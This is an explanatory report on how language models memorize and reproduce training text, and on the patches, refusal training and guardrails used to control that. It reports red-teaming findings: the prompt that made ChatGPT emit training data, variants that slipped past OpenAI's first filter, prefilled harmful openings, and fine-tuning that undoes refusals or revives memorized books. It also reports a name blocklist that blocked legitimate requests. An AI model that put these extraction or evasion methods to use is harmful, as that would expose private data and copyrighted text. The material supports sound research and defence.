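# Controlling language models' reproduction of training data: patching and its alternatives

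## How language models come to repeat their training data

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, such as web pages, books, news articles, source code and forum posts. Most of what the model writes does not appear in any of those documents, but it sometimes reproduces part of its training text word for word or nearly so. That text may be a page of a novel, a private person's phone number or a function from a software project. Models also pick up attitudes from their training text, which they can express in new words.

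Developers mostly deal with a model's repetition of its training data after training. They block prompts known to trigger it, teach the model to refuse certain requests, and check its output before the user sees it. A patch is a measure that stops one known trigger or output but leaves the text in the model. Some researchers would rather remove the text from the model, keep the model from absorbing it, or store it separately. Choosing between these approaches requires some idea of how the text gets into a model and how it comes out again.

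### Predicting one token at a time

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A separate sampling step picks one, adds it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back into the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, illustrate this with the words "once upon a". A model trained on plenty of fairy tales might give "time" a probability of 95 percent. The rest of the vocabulary would share the other 5 percent, with a little going to "midnight" because Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" begins "Once upon a midnight dreary".

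In the sampling step, greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. Most products instead pick each token at random according to the probabilities, so a chatbot can answer the same question differently twice. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common.

The probabilities come from the model's weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the training algorithm takes a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is all later training that shapes the model's behaviour, using data such as sample conversations, human judgements of which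 answer is better, and examples of refusals. Without it, a model that receives a question might well continue with more questions.

Suppose that one passage occurs hundreds of times in the training data. Each occurrence raises the probability of the same tokens after the same predecessors, until the correct next token has a probability close to 1 at each position. The model can then reproduce the passage from its opening. It gives nearly all its probability to the next token of the passage, the sampling step adds that token to the sequence, and the longer, more specific context tends to make the following token even more certain. After "once upon a midnight", for example, almost the only likely next word is "dreary". The model generates the passage one token at a time, through the same computation that it uses to generate a new sentence.

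A language model generates text without looking anything up. Unlike a computer's file system, it does not keep each document in its own place or maintain an index of where everything is. Cooper and Grimmelmann explain that any one weight may contribute to many different outputs, and that the trace of a particular text generally runs through many weights. A developer therefore cannot inspect the weights and list the passages that the model can reproduce. There is also no general way to work out which prompts would make the model produce a given passage. This is a problem for anyone who relies on patches, because they can block only the triggers that someone has found.

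### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

People use the word "memorize" loosely, which causes trouble in copyright lawsuits. Cooper and Grimmelmann, a computer scientist and a law professor, therefore drew on the technical literature to write definitions for lawyers. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of that piece. The model regurgitates the piece when it outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one. Regurgitation is called extraction when the user set out to get the copy.

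The definitions exclude some outputs that draw recognizably on the training data. One of the essay's examples is a set of generated pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is recognizable, and the pictures may raise copyright problems, but the training data contained no such image for the model to memorize. The model combined things it had learned separately. Similar reasoning would apply to a new paragraph in the style of a living novelist.

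Memorization is a property of the weights and arises during training, whereas extraction and regurgitation happen when someone runs the model. A model can therefore contain text that no user ever sees. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this with Google Books, which holds complete scans but permanently withholds some pages and snippets. They call the analogy imperfect. Google can list the pages it holds and those it withholds, but the developer of a language model has no such list.

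Some people dispute that a language model contains the text it reproduces. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the idea by pointing out that a sufficiently exact set of instructions for measuring a toothpick would also yield the day's lead article from the *New York Times*. On this view, a user who extracts an article has supplied it through the prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer with the example of a trivial program that prints whatever the user types. Anyone can get any article out of it, but it obviously contains none of them. A language model differs from the program and the toothpick, which work equally well for any article. It continues with text that was not in the prompt, and does so for only some documents, whatever the user tries.

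AI companies have made a related argument. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told a court that its models' parameters store statistical correlations, not the texts of the training data. This is a fair description of the storage format. But a correlation can be as general as the width of a high-definition video frame or as specific as the fact that "regarded" follows "widely" in the opening of a Douglas Adams novel, and a model that has learned enough of the specific ones can reproduce the novel. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) similarly describes memorization as an imprint on the weights strong enough for the text to come out again. A German court and an English court have disagreed on whether the model itself is legally a copy.

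### The fifty-token test

Researchers can't read memorized text directly from a model's weights, so they measure it by prompting the model to reproduce it. The usual test takes a 100-token passage from a training document, gives the model the first 50 tokens, and lets it continue under greedy decoding. If the next 50 tokens match the original exactly, the passage counts as extractable. In the data that Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) examined in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, 50 tokens come to about 25 words, or 127 characters. That is well over the length of a typical English sentence, and long enough that a match is rarely due to chance.

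Exact matching is a strict test. Cooper and Grimmelmann reprint an example in which a model continued an encyclopedia entry on a sea snail with two sentences identical to the source, but failed the test because it then wrote the heading "Description" where the source has "Distribution".

Carlini and colleagues used the test to find out what makes memorization more common. They tested the four freely available GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and were all trained on an 825-gigabyte public collection called the Pile. Testing every passage would have taken more than 30 years on a single graphics processor, so they drew samples. Their main sample deliberately over-represented passages that occur many times in the Pile. It is useful for showing trends, but its percentages are much too high to describe the training data as a whole.

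The first trend is that larger models reproduce more of their training data. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sample. Larger models are also better at guessing how a text goes on, but this explains little of the effect. Carlini and colleagues tested it by running the same passages through GPT-2, an older family of similar size that OpenAI had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of them, against 40 percent for the comparable GPT-Neo model, and its figure did not grow with the size of the model. The passages it completed were mostly number sequences, stock phrases and repetitions of the same few tokens.

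Models are also more likely to memorize passages that are repeated in the training data. The share of extractable passages rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, from 2 copies to about 900. Passages with only a few copies were seldom extractable, but some were, which is why deduplication (removing repeated passages) reduces memorization but doesn't eliminate it.

The third driver is the length of the opening that the user supplies. Given 50 tokens of the original text, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of the sample, and given 450 tokens, the same model completed 65 percent. Some memorized text appears only when the prompt is long and specific enough. Ordinary users are therefore less likely to come across it, but an auditor who tries only short openings will also miss it and may certify that a model has memorized less than it has.

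These models are old and small by present standards, and the work now matters mainly as the origin of the three trends. It also raised estimates of how much models memorize. An earlier attack on GPT-2 had identified only 600 memorized examples in 40 gigabytes of training text, while Carlini and colleagues showed that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1 percent of the Pile.

### From yes or no to a probability

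The fifty-token test checks a single continuation produced by greedy decoding, whereas users of a real product get randomly sampled text and can ask again. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what the single attempt can miss. Pythia 12B, an open research model, continued a training passage correctly for 36 tokens, but at the next position the correct token was only the second most probable. Greedy decoding chose the most probable token instead, the text drifted away from the original, and the test recorded a failure. Under random sampling, the same model produces the whole correct continuation 16.2 percent of the time.

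The remedy is to calculate how probable the passage is. Call the probability of its first token, given the opening, p₁; the probability of the second, given the opening and the first token, p₂; and so on. The probability p of the whole 50-token continuation is then the product

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

The chance that one sample fails to contain the passage is 1 − p. The chance that n independent samples all fail is (1 − p)^n. So the chance of seeing the passage at least once in n samples is

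1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, p is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, and the passage appears in more than half of all attempts. At 0.9 per token, p falls to about 0.005. A tester who tries once will almost certainly conclude that the model does not reproduce the passage, yet about 135 samples give an even chance of seeing it, and 1,000 samples raise that chance to about 0.99. At 0.5 per token, p is roughly one in a quadrillion, too low for the passage to appear in any realistic number of attempts.

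A researcher can get this number without drawing the thousand samples by running the full passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this method on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 samples for each, and the observed frequencies matched the formula. They also found that greedy testing underestimates extraction most for larger models and for text with many copies in the data, the same cases that the older work had singled out.

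Hayes and colleagues do not set a threshold for how small p should be, because the answer depends on the text. Someone trying to extract a phone number or a credit card number can check each candidate by other means, so a correct output on the 200th attempt is as useful as one on the first. Someone trying to extract the next paragraph of a novel would have 200 versions and no way to tell which is genuine. For the operator of a popular service, n also includes attempts by every user who happens to supply the same opening, so an output that is rare for any one prompt may still appear often over a month.

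### Whole books in open-weight models

These figures are averages over many passages, but an author usually wants to know about one book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied the probabilistic test to 200 books and 14 models with public weights in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Most of the models had certainly or very probably trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles, or on parts of the same books. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters, which makes about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*, and calculated p for the second half of each window. They counted a continuation as extractable if p was at least 0.1 percent, then calculated the share of each book's characters that fell inside at least one extractable continuation.

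They also tested whether models could reach that threshold by lucky guessing. To do this, they ran Meta's Llama models that had finished training before 2025 on books published that year. In one of these books, a novel, no passage reached a probability of even one in a quadrillion, except the copyright notice and some popular quotations. The 0.1 percent threshold is therefore extremely cautious, and the results almost certainly understate how much the models have memorized.

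The models had memorized very little of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, the figure was under 2 percent for most of the 200 books. But it had memorized about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. It had memorized about 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* and less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel whose author sued Meta. Cooper and colleagues also showed that the model could generate a near-exact copy of the entire first Harry Potter book, a result they describe as extreme and unrepresentative of most of the other books they tested.

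Averages hide how much memorization varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3. A defendant can call that a rare bug, but a model with the same average could still have memorized all of *1984*. The 200 books do not give a reliable average either, since the researchers picked only half of them at random and chose the rest partly because they were famous or because their authors were suing.

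As in earlier studies, models reproduce more when given longer openings. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 percent with 50 tokens supplied to nearly 80 percent with 800. Larger models also generally memorize more, though not for every title. But size cannot explain why DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, models of similar size from other developers, cover only about 4 and 6 percent of *The Alchemist*, or why newer Llama models typically memorize more from the same book than older ones of the same size class. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to choices made in training. This offers some hope of preventing memorization at that stage, although the choices responsible are mostly not public.

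The test suits base models, which continue a text. A chatbot given 50 tokens of a novel will often reply to them instead, so a low score would be weak evidence of what its weights contain.

### Repetition that people want

Reproducing training text is not always a fault. A user who asks for the opening of the Gettysburg Address wants Lincoln's words, and a programmer who asks for a standard open-source licence needs the exact text, because a paraphrase could change its legal effect. Many facts, such as chemical formulas and dates, have only one correct form. Cooper and Grimmelmann's examples of acceptable reproduction include the alphabetical list of the fifty US states, public-domain works such as Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, and works the developer has licensed.

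Wanted and unwanted repetition arise in the same way. When Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, the little it could reproduce from one recent book of essays consisted of quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and lines from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The model very likely learned these from the web, where they are widely copied. Models reproduce copyright notices for the same reason. The number of copies in the training data does not indicate whether the author objects to reproduction, and a measure that suppressed every verbatim passage would block the Bible verses along with the novels. A good control therefore has to distinguish wanted from unwanted repetition, which is harder than reducing the total amount.

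### Where developers can intervene

A developer can intervene at six points between collecting the training data and showing the user the output. The interventions differ mainly in what happens to the memorized text.

| Place | What the developer can change | What happens to the memorized text |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which documents go in, and how many copies of each | Less of it forms |
| Training | The objective and the procedure that adjusts the weights | Less of it forms |
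| Weights | The finished model, through changes aimed at chosen text | The aim is to remove it |
| Post-training | How the model responds to requests, including when it refuses | It may well remain, and appear less often |
| Generation | Which prompts reach the model, and how the system picks each token | It remains |
| Output | The finished text, before the user sees it | It remains |

Some countermeasures follow from these causes. Carlini and colleagues suggested that providers limit the length of prompts, because longer prompts bring out more training text. Hayes and colleagues mention limits on how often a user may query the model, because repeated attempts raise the chance of extracting training text. Both measures leave the model's weights unchanged, and the first is less practical now that people routinely give models entire documents to work on.

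Controls on generation and output also depend on who runs the model. A company that offers a chatbot over the internet can apply a filter for every user. Once it publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama, anyone can run the model without the filter, and the published weights still contain whatever the model memorized.

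## Patching one case at a time

In November 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported that an unusual kind of prompt made OpenAI's ChatGPT stop writing conversationally and write more like a base model. In that state it emitted training data about 150 times more often than usual. Until then, regurgitation in ChatGPT had seemed to be under control, because standard extraction tests almost never drew training text from it. The same tests drew training text from smaller open models less than 1 percent of the time.

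In the worst case the researchers measured, more than 5 percent of ChatGPT's output consisted of exact copies of training text at least 50 tokens long. They recovered several megabytes of training text for about 200 dollars and estimated that a bigger budget would yield around a gigabyte. Some of it was personal information, such as a real email address and phone number. To check that ChatGPT had not invented plausible text, they compared its output with roughly 10 terabytes of web pages older than the model.

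The figure of 150 shows how much a test of normal behaviour can miss. It does not describe what ordinary users saw, since few would ever write such a prompt. ChatGPT had about a hundred million weekly users at the time, and as far as the researchers could tell, none had noticed the behaviour. Nasr came across it in July 2023 while working on something else. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorized little. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues advised developers to test the base model as well as the finished product.

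### Exploits and vulnerabilities

The researchers described their finding using two terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could attack, and an exploit is a particular attack that uses it. Their example is a website that builds database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor asked for a username can instead type a command that deletes a table of records. The owner could install a firewall that rejects any request containing the words of that command. This would stop the attack, but an attacker could get the same result in other ways. The lasting repair is to rewrite the program so that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command.

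The odd prompt used against ChatGPT exploited two vulnerabilities, the model's memorized text and its tendency to depart from its trained behaviour. A filter that catches the prompt fixes neither. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, found that variants of the prompt still worked after OpenAI's first filter. They reported the variants on 24 January 2024, and OpenAI had widened the filter by 29 January.

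*Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024) later sorted flaws by how easy they are to fix. A flaw is patchable if a system's developers can prevent further attacks by changing the system. Most website flaws are patchable because the owner can change one server and every visitor gets the new version. A break in a widely used encryption method is at the other extreme. The method's inventors could publish a better one the next day, but anyone who had already downloaded files encrypted with the old method could still decrypt them.

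Carlini considers the ChatGPT exploit patchable, which is why his group gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing. OpenAI could stop the exploit because everyone reached the model through its servers, but the memorized text remained in the model, so the earlier warning that a patch is not a fix still applies. If OpenAI had published the weights, the same flaw would have resembled the broken encryption, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

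### Blocked prompts

A developer who learns of a prompt that brings out training text can block similar prompts before they reach the model, or train the model to refuse them. But someone has to find the prompt first. In the ChatGPT case, outside researchers noticed the strange behaviour on 11 July 2023, recognized it as training data on 31 July and sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August. OpenAI's later change to the filter came within five days of the report, so repair can be quick once the developer knows what to look for.

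This kind of patch has little effect on ordinary users as long as the blocked prompts are strange ones. As the developer widens the filter to catch variants, it also blocks more harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones.

### Refusals for named works

Developers can also train a model to decline requests for the text of particular works, or of a whole class of works such as song lyrics. This changes only how the model replies, and the developer or a rights holder has to know which works are at risk.

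A refusal rule that depends on the user naming a work will miss requests that don't name one. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic*, the publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO allege in their lawsuit that Anthropic's chatbot Claude returned the words of "American Pie" when asked for a new song on a certain subject, with no title mentioned. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) says that Claude gave exact or near-exact lyrics for all 499 songs in the case when investigators asked for them directly, and reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of indirect requests.

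These are one side's claims, and they may be weak evidence of how well refusals work. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports the publishers' claim that Anthropic added its copyright controls only after they sued. If so, some of the outputs may predate those controls. Anthropic says that it had long used such controls and later strengthened them, and that the publishers' own agents wrote many of the prompts in question, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

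A model that reacts to a song's title puts legitimate uses at risk. A critic may want two lines to comment on, and a songwriter may want help with her own lyrics, but the model will respond to them as it would to someone who wants a free copy.

### Hard-coded names

The crudest patch is a list of words that the system must not output. In late November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that it stopped with an error message whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. The AI Incident Database's entry *David Mayer* lists five other names reported to have the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Ars Technica traced the errors to a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before the user receives it.

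Hood's name was probably the first on the list. ChatGPT had told people that Hood, an Australian mayor, was found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers say he was the one who reported the bribes. Fortune (2023) reported that Hood learned of ChatGPT's claim from members of the public and that his lawyers then took action. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica report, dates the filter to April 2023 and says OpenAI built it to stop false statements about people. He was commenting on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, which had called the explanations for the list speculation.

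False statements are a different problem from memorized text, but the same kind of filter could block a memorized phone number, and this episode shows its drawbacks. The filter reacts to the name, not the claim, so it blocks true statements about Hood as well as false ones. It also affects everyone who shares a blocked name. One David Mayer was a theatre historian in Britain, and another is a member of the Rothschild family. Tangermann reports in *ChatGPT Crashes If You Mention the Name “David Mayer”* that users had to open a new window to continue. Edwards describes in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* how an outsider could use a blocked name to interrupt someone else's session. The filter also missed other forms of a blocked name.

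It also took outsiders to notice that the patch had gone wrong. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake and that it had fixed the error, according to a second report in the AI Incident Database. IFLScience's *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name David Mayer* reported that Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said his name had been blocked "for a while" and that he had never asked for the block. Someone has to review the old entries on a list of this kind as well as add new ones.

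### Notice and fix: the song lyrics agreement

The publishers' lawsuit led to a more formal arrangement. The publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 and asked the court for two interim orders, one to keep Anthropic's controls on lyrics in place and one to forbid training on their lyrics. The parties settled the first request, and Judge Eumi Lee approved their agreement on 2 January 2025.

Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) calls the controls "guardrails". Anthropic has to maintain them on its existing models and apply them consistently to new ones, covering both what users type and what the model writes. It may change them as long as they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers find that Claude still reproduces their lyrics, they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must then investigate and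 explain in detail when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it does not intend to. The publishers can go to the court at any point.

This relies on the rights holders to notice problems. These publishers know their own songs and can afford to test a chatbot, so they are better placed than Hood was, but a single songwriter may have neither the time nor the lawyers. The procedure covers every composition these publishers own or control, not only the 500 or so in the lawsuit, but it does not cover anyone else's. Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026) describes a separate suit that the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley filed against Anthropic on 23 October 2026. The guardrails may well protect those owners' lyrics too, but the agreement gives them no right to an investigation or an answer.

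The agreement does not describe how the guardrails work or set a standard for how effective they must be. It calls for a response "expeditiously" but sets no specific deadline. The publishers can report that the guardrails let too much through, but the agreement provides no way for users to report that they block too much. If Claude refuses to quote a line for a music teacher, the agreement does not require anyone to look into it.

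It is also unclear how well the arrangement has worked. In a second lawsuit, over more than 20,000 songs, the same publishers say that Claude still reproduces their lyrics. Anthropic answered in August 2026 that the complaint "lacks even a single example", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit*. The lack of an example doesn't show that the guardrails work, but the publishers had good reason to include one if they had it. *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Judge Lee dismissed claims in that suit on 4 November and allowed the publishers to amend them.

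The agreement stayed in force after Judge Lee refused in March 2025 to forbid training on the lyrics, as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit* noted. The publishers can send notices for as long as the first lawsuit lasts, and it was still open in the autumn of 2026. Judge Lee heard arguments on 21 October but did not rule, The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence* reported. At a hearing on 30 October, she complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue, according to Atkins (2026), in *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

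In October 2025 Judge Lee let the publishers proceed with a claim that Anthropic had knowingly contributed to infringement by its users. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that Anthropic's guardrails supported the allegation, because a system that analyses prompts and outputs can alert the company to infringing ones. The publishers have since dropped that claim, so no court will decide it in this case. Other developers may still be wary of looking for leaks if they conclude that doing so creates evidence that they knew about them.

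### Can patching keep pace?

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues warned that other exploits might look nothing like theirs. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Call any kind of prompt or conversation that brings out a given passage a route to it. Suppose that there are 50 routes, that the developer closes each with a probability of 0.95, and that success with one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all 50 are closed is then

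0.95^50 ≈ 0.08.

If the developer has a 95 percent chance of closing each route, there is still a 92 percent chance that at least one stays open, and on average two or three do. To have a 95 percent chance of closing them all, the developer would need about a 99.9 percent chance of closing each one.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every route needs a separate fix. Routes often work for the same reason, so one change can close several of them. If k independent fixes cover all 50 routes and each fix works with probability 0.95, the chance of closing every route is 0.95^k.

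| How the routes are grouped | Fixes needed | Chance that all 50 are closed |
|---|---|---|
| Each route needs its own fix | 50 | 0.08 |
| Ten families of five | 10 | 0.60 |
| Five families of ten | 5 | 0.77 |
| One fix covers everything | 1 | 0.95 |

Repeated patching also helps. If the developer goes over the 50 separate routes a second time, again closing each open one with a probability of 0.95, the chance that a given route is closed rises to 0.9975, and the chance that all of them are closed rises from 0.08 to 0.88. The second round is unlikely to go as well as the first, however, because the routes that escaped the first search are probably the hardest to find. With 500 routes, even two rounds at the same rate would leave only a 0.29 chance of closing them all.

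These numbers are invented for illustration, since nobody knows how many routes lead to any real passage. The real cases suggest that routes come in related groups. OpenAI's wider filter dealt with a group of variants at once, and the name filter stopped every answer containing a listed name, whatever the user had asked. A check on the finished text can also cover many routes, because they all end in the same passage. The alleged "American Pie" output points the other way, because the request behind it was an ordinary one that someone listing forbidden titles would be unlikely to think of.

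If new routes appear at a steady rate, the average number open at any moment is that rate multiplied by the average time each stays open. For example, if two new routes appear every month, and each takes two months to discover and one month to repair, six will be open on average. A developer that cuts the repair time to a week will still have about four and a half open, because discovery still takes two months. New models add to the work because they may have memorized other passages or respond to other prompts, and fixes for an old model may not carry over. This is presumably why the publishers wanted the guardrails to apply to future models as well.

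### When a patch is enough

One reply is that ordinary software also has an endless supply of flaws, and people secure it by patching. Carlini says that in the early 2010s he found at least a hundred flaws in web applications and reported them all, and that the developers fixed them. Nobody concluded that websites were impossible to secure.

The comparison only partly supports the patching of language models. A web developer can usually repair the vulnerability itself by finding and rewriting the faulty lines of code. The equivalent for a language model would be to remove the memorized passage, but most of the measures described above resemble the firewall that looks for forbidden words. Carlini also gives an example from ordinary software in which individual repairs were not enough. He and a colleague found flaws in more than half of the Chrome extensions they studied. They let the developers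 fix the flaws first, then published their findings because those fixes would not stop other people from making the same kind of mistake.

Still, a developer does not always need to close every route. A patch may be enough when few routes exist, or when a handful of fixes covers most of them. It helps if the developer also controls access to the model, because it can then watch for repeated attempts and give every user the repaired version at once. Whether a patch is enough also depends on how much harm a single failure does. If a chatbot occasionally prints a verse that is already on hundreds of websites, another copy does little harm, and the developer can fix the problem when someone reports it. But if it prints a private phone number, the owner cannot make the number private again once a stranger has seen it, and may never learn where the stranger got it.

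## Post-training and refusals as a means of control

A developer can block a specific prompt or song title only after learning about it, but a model post-trained on examples of declining requests for song lyrics will usually also decline requests that were not among the examples. This training is a large part of why chatbots recite their training data less often than base models do. But it works by changing which outputs are likely, and memorized text can remain in the model.

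### What post-training changes

Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning. The developer collects sample conversations and trains the model to predict the replies in them, much as it learned to predict text in pretraining. For a request x and a sample reply made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …].

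This makes the sample reply more probable, and the model learns to answer questions instead of continuing them.

Preference learning typically comes next. People, or another model, compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Both methods normally discourage large changes from the starting model.

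Refusal training applies the same methods to requests that the model should decline. If the request is for the full text of a recent novel, the sample reply is a short apology. In a preference pair, the apology is ranked above the text of the novel. The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so when training makes the apology's first word, "I", more likely, the novel's first word becomes less likely.

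These objectives score only the model's replies to the requests in the training data, not what its weights contain. If two models give the same refusals, they get the same score, even if one has lost the novel completely and the other still has it but declines every request for it. A model that has memorized the novel needs a much smaller change to refuse every request for it than to lose it. Further training may incidentally damage some of the stored text, but the objectives do not reward this.

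### Refusals a few words deep

Refusal training could make a passage count as non-extractable by changing the probability of only its first token. In the earlier example of a 50-token passage, each token has a probability of 0.99, and the whole passage has a probability of about 0.61. If training cuts the first token's probability to 0.001 and leaves the other 49 unchanged, the passage's probability falls to about 0.0006, below the 0.001 threshold at which Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable. But once the first token is in place, the rest of the passage still has a probability of about 0.61.

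Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that real refusal training comes close to this pattern. They studied requests for harmful help, such as instructions for a burglary, rather than requests for memorized text. They mainly tested the base and chat versions of two small models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. When given 330 harmful requests, the chat versions began about 96 percent of their replies with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

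Starting an answer with a stock refusal phrase was enough to prevent most harmful answers. The Llama base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the figure to 2.1 percent. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. A base model's training data contains many refusals, so the model can already continue one. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin a refusal.

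Qi and colleagues tested whether post-training had taken this shortcut by comparing each chat model's predictions with those of its base model at every position of a harmful answer. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. The chat models almost never produced harmful content when they started an answer from scratch, but they did so more than half the time when the beginning of a harmful answer was already in place.

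Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write sample replies do not write half a harmful answer and then an apology, so instruction tuning has no examples of a model stopping partway. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the later part of a harmful answer, so the training has little there to penalize.

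The same shallowness makes refusals easy to lose. In one test, a few steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. A customer who fine-tunes on harmless data can also weaken refusals without meaning to. Fine-tuning on summaries of everyday conversations raised the same model's rate to 23.4 percent, although school mathematics raised it only to 3.3 percent, and Gemma's rate barely changed with either dataset.

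Developers can train models to refuse even after they have begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues made training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after a random number of tokens and a refusal follows. After training on these, Llama 2 continued a harmful opening in at most 4.5 percent of cases, down from between 42 and 57 percent, and its general quality fell only slightly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another training method, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead relies on the finding that harmfulness becomes easier to detect in a model's internal state as the answer grows longer, provided that the state is read at certain inserted markers.

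If these methods also work for copying, a model could stop partway through a memorized passage as well as refuse to start it. That would block more ways of extracting the passage, but the passage would still be in the weights. Training a model to stop copying may also be harder than training it to stop a harmful answer, because burglary instructions are recognizable from their content, while a protected paragraph can look like any other good prose.

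### The same books at three stages of training

The best evidence that post-training leaves memorized books in place comes from Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They used Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model that Meta published in both base and instruction-tuned versions. They could therefore test the same books before post-training, after it, and after fine-tuning the model on novels by an author who had written none of the tested books. Their score is the percentage of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five words.

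| Stage of Llama 3.1 405B | Share of a book's words covered |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.5–24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on other books | 49.7–80.3% |

The longest run from the base model was 2,680 words. The instruction-tuned weights must still have held much of the memorized text, because the later fine-tuning data did not contain the tested books and could not have supplied their wording. After instruction tuning, however, a tester might have concluded that most of the text was gone. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning data was entirely in English.

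The scores after fine-tuning stayed below the base model's maximum. Post-training may have damaged some of the memorized text, or the fine-tuning may have failed to recover all of it.

Liu and colleagues found similar effects in three models from other developers (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1). They fine-tuned each model on a task that a commercial writing assistant might perform, then prompted it with descriptions of the tested books but no passages from them. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored an average of 7.4 percent on 81 books and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on one author's novels, the three models averaged 48.5 percent on 51 books by other authors. Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave similar results.

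The unmodified GPT-4o did not refuse these requests, but wrote the requested scene in its own words. Its post-training had therefore changed the choice of words throughout the reply, rather than just adding a refusal at the start. Shallow refusals explain why a safeguard can collapse quickly, but they do not fully explain this result. A defence that protects only the first few tokens of a reply might not have prevented it.

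Two control experiments examined the cause. Fine-tuning on public-domain novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on copyrighted ones, while fine-tuning on computer-generated stories raised the score only slightly and produced almost no long runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning revives memorized text when its data overlaps with what the model saw in pretraining. Old novels are common on the web, unlike newly generated stories. This explanation is plausible, but both controls used only one test book, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Generated stories may also differ from published novels in vocabulary and style, so the experiments cannot fully separate the effect of familiarity from that of literary style.

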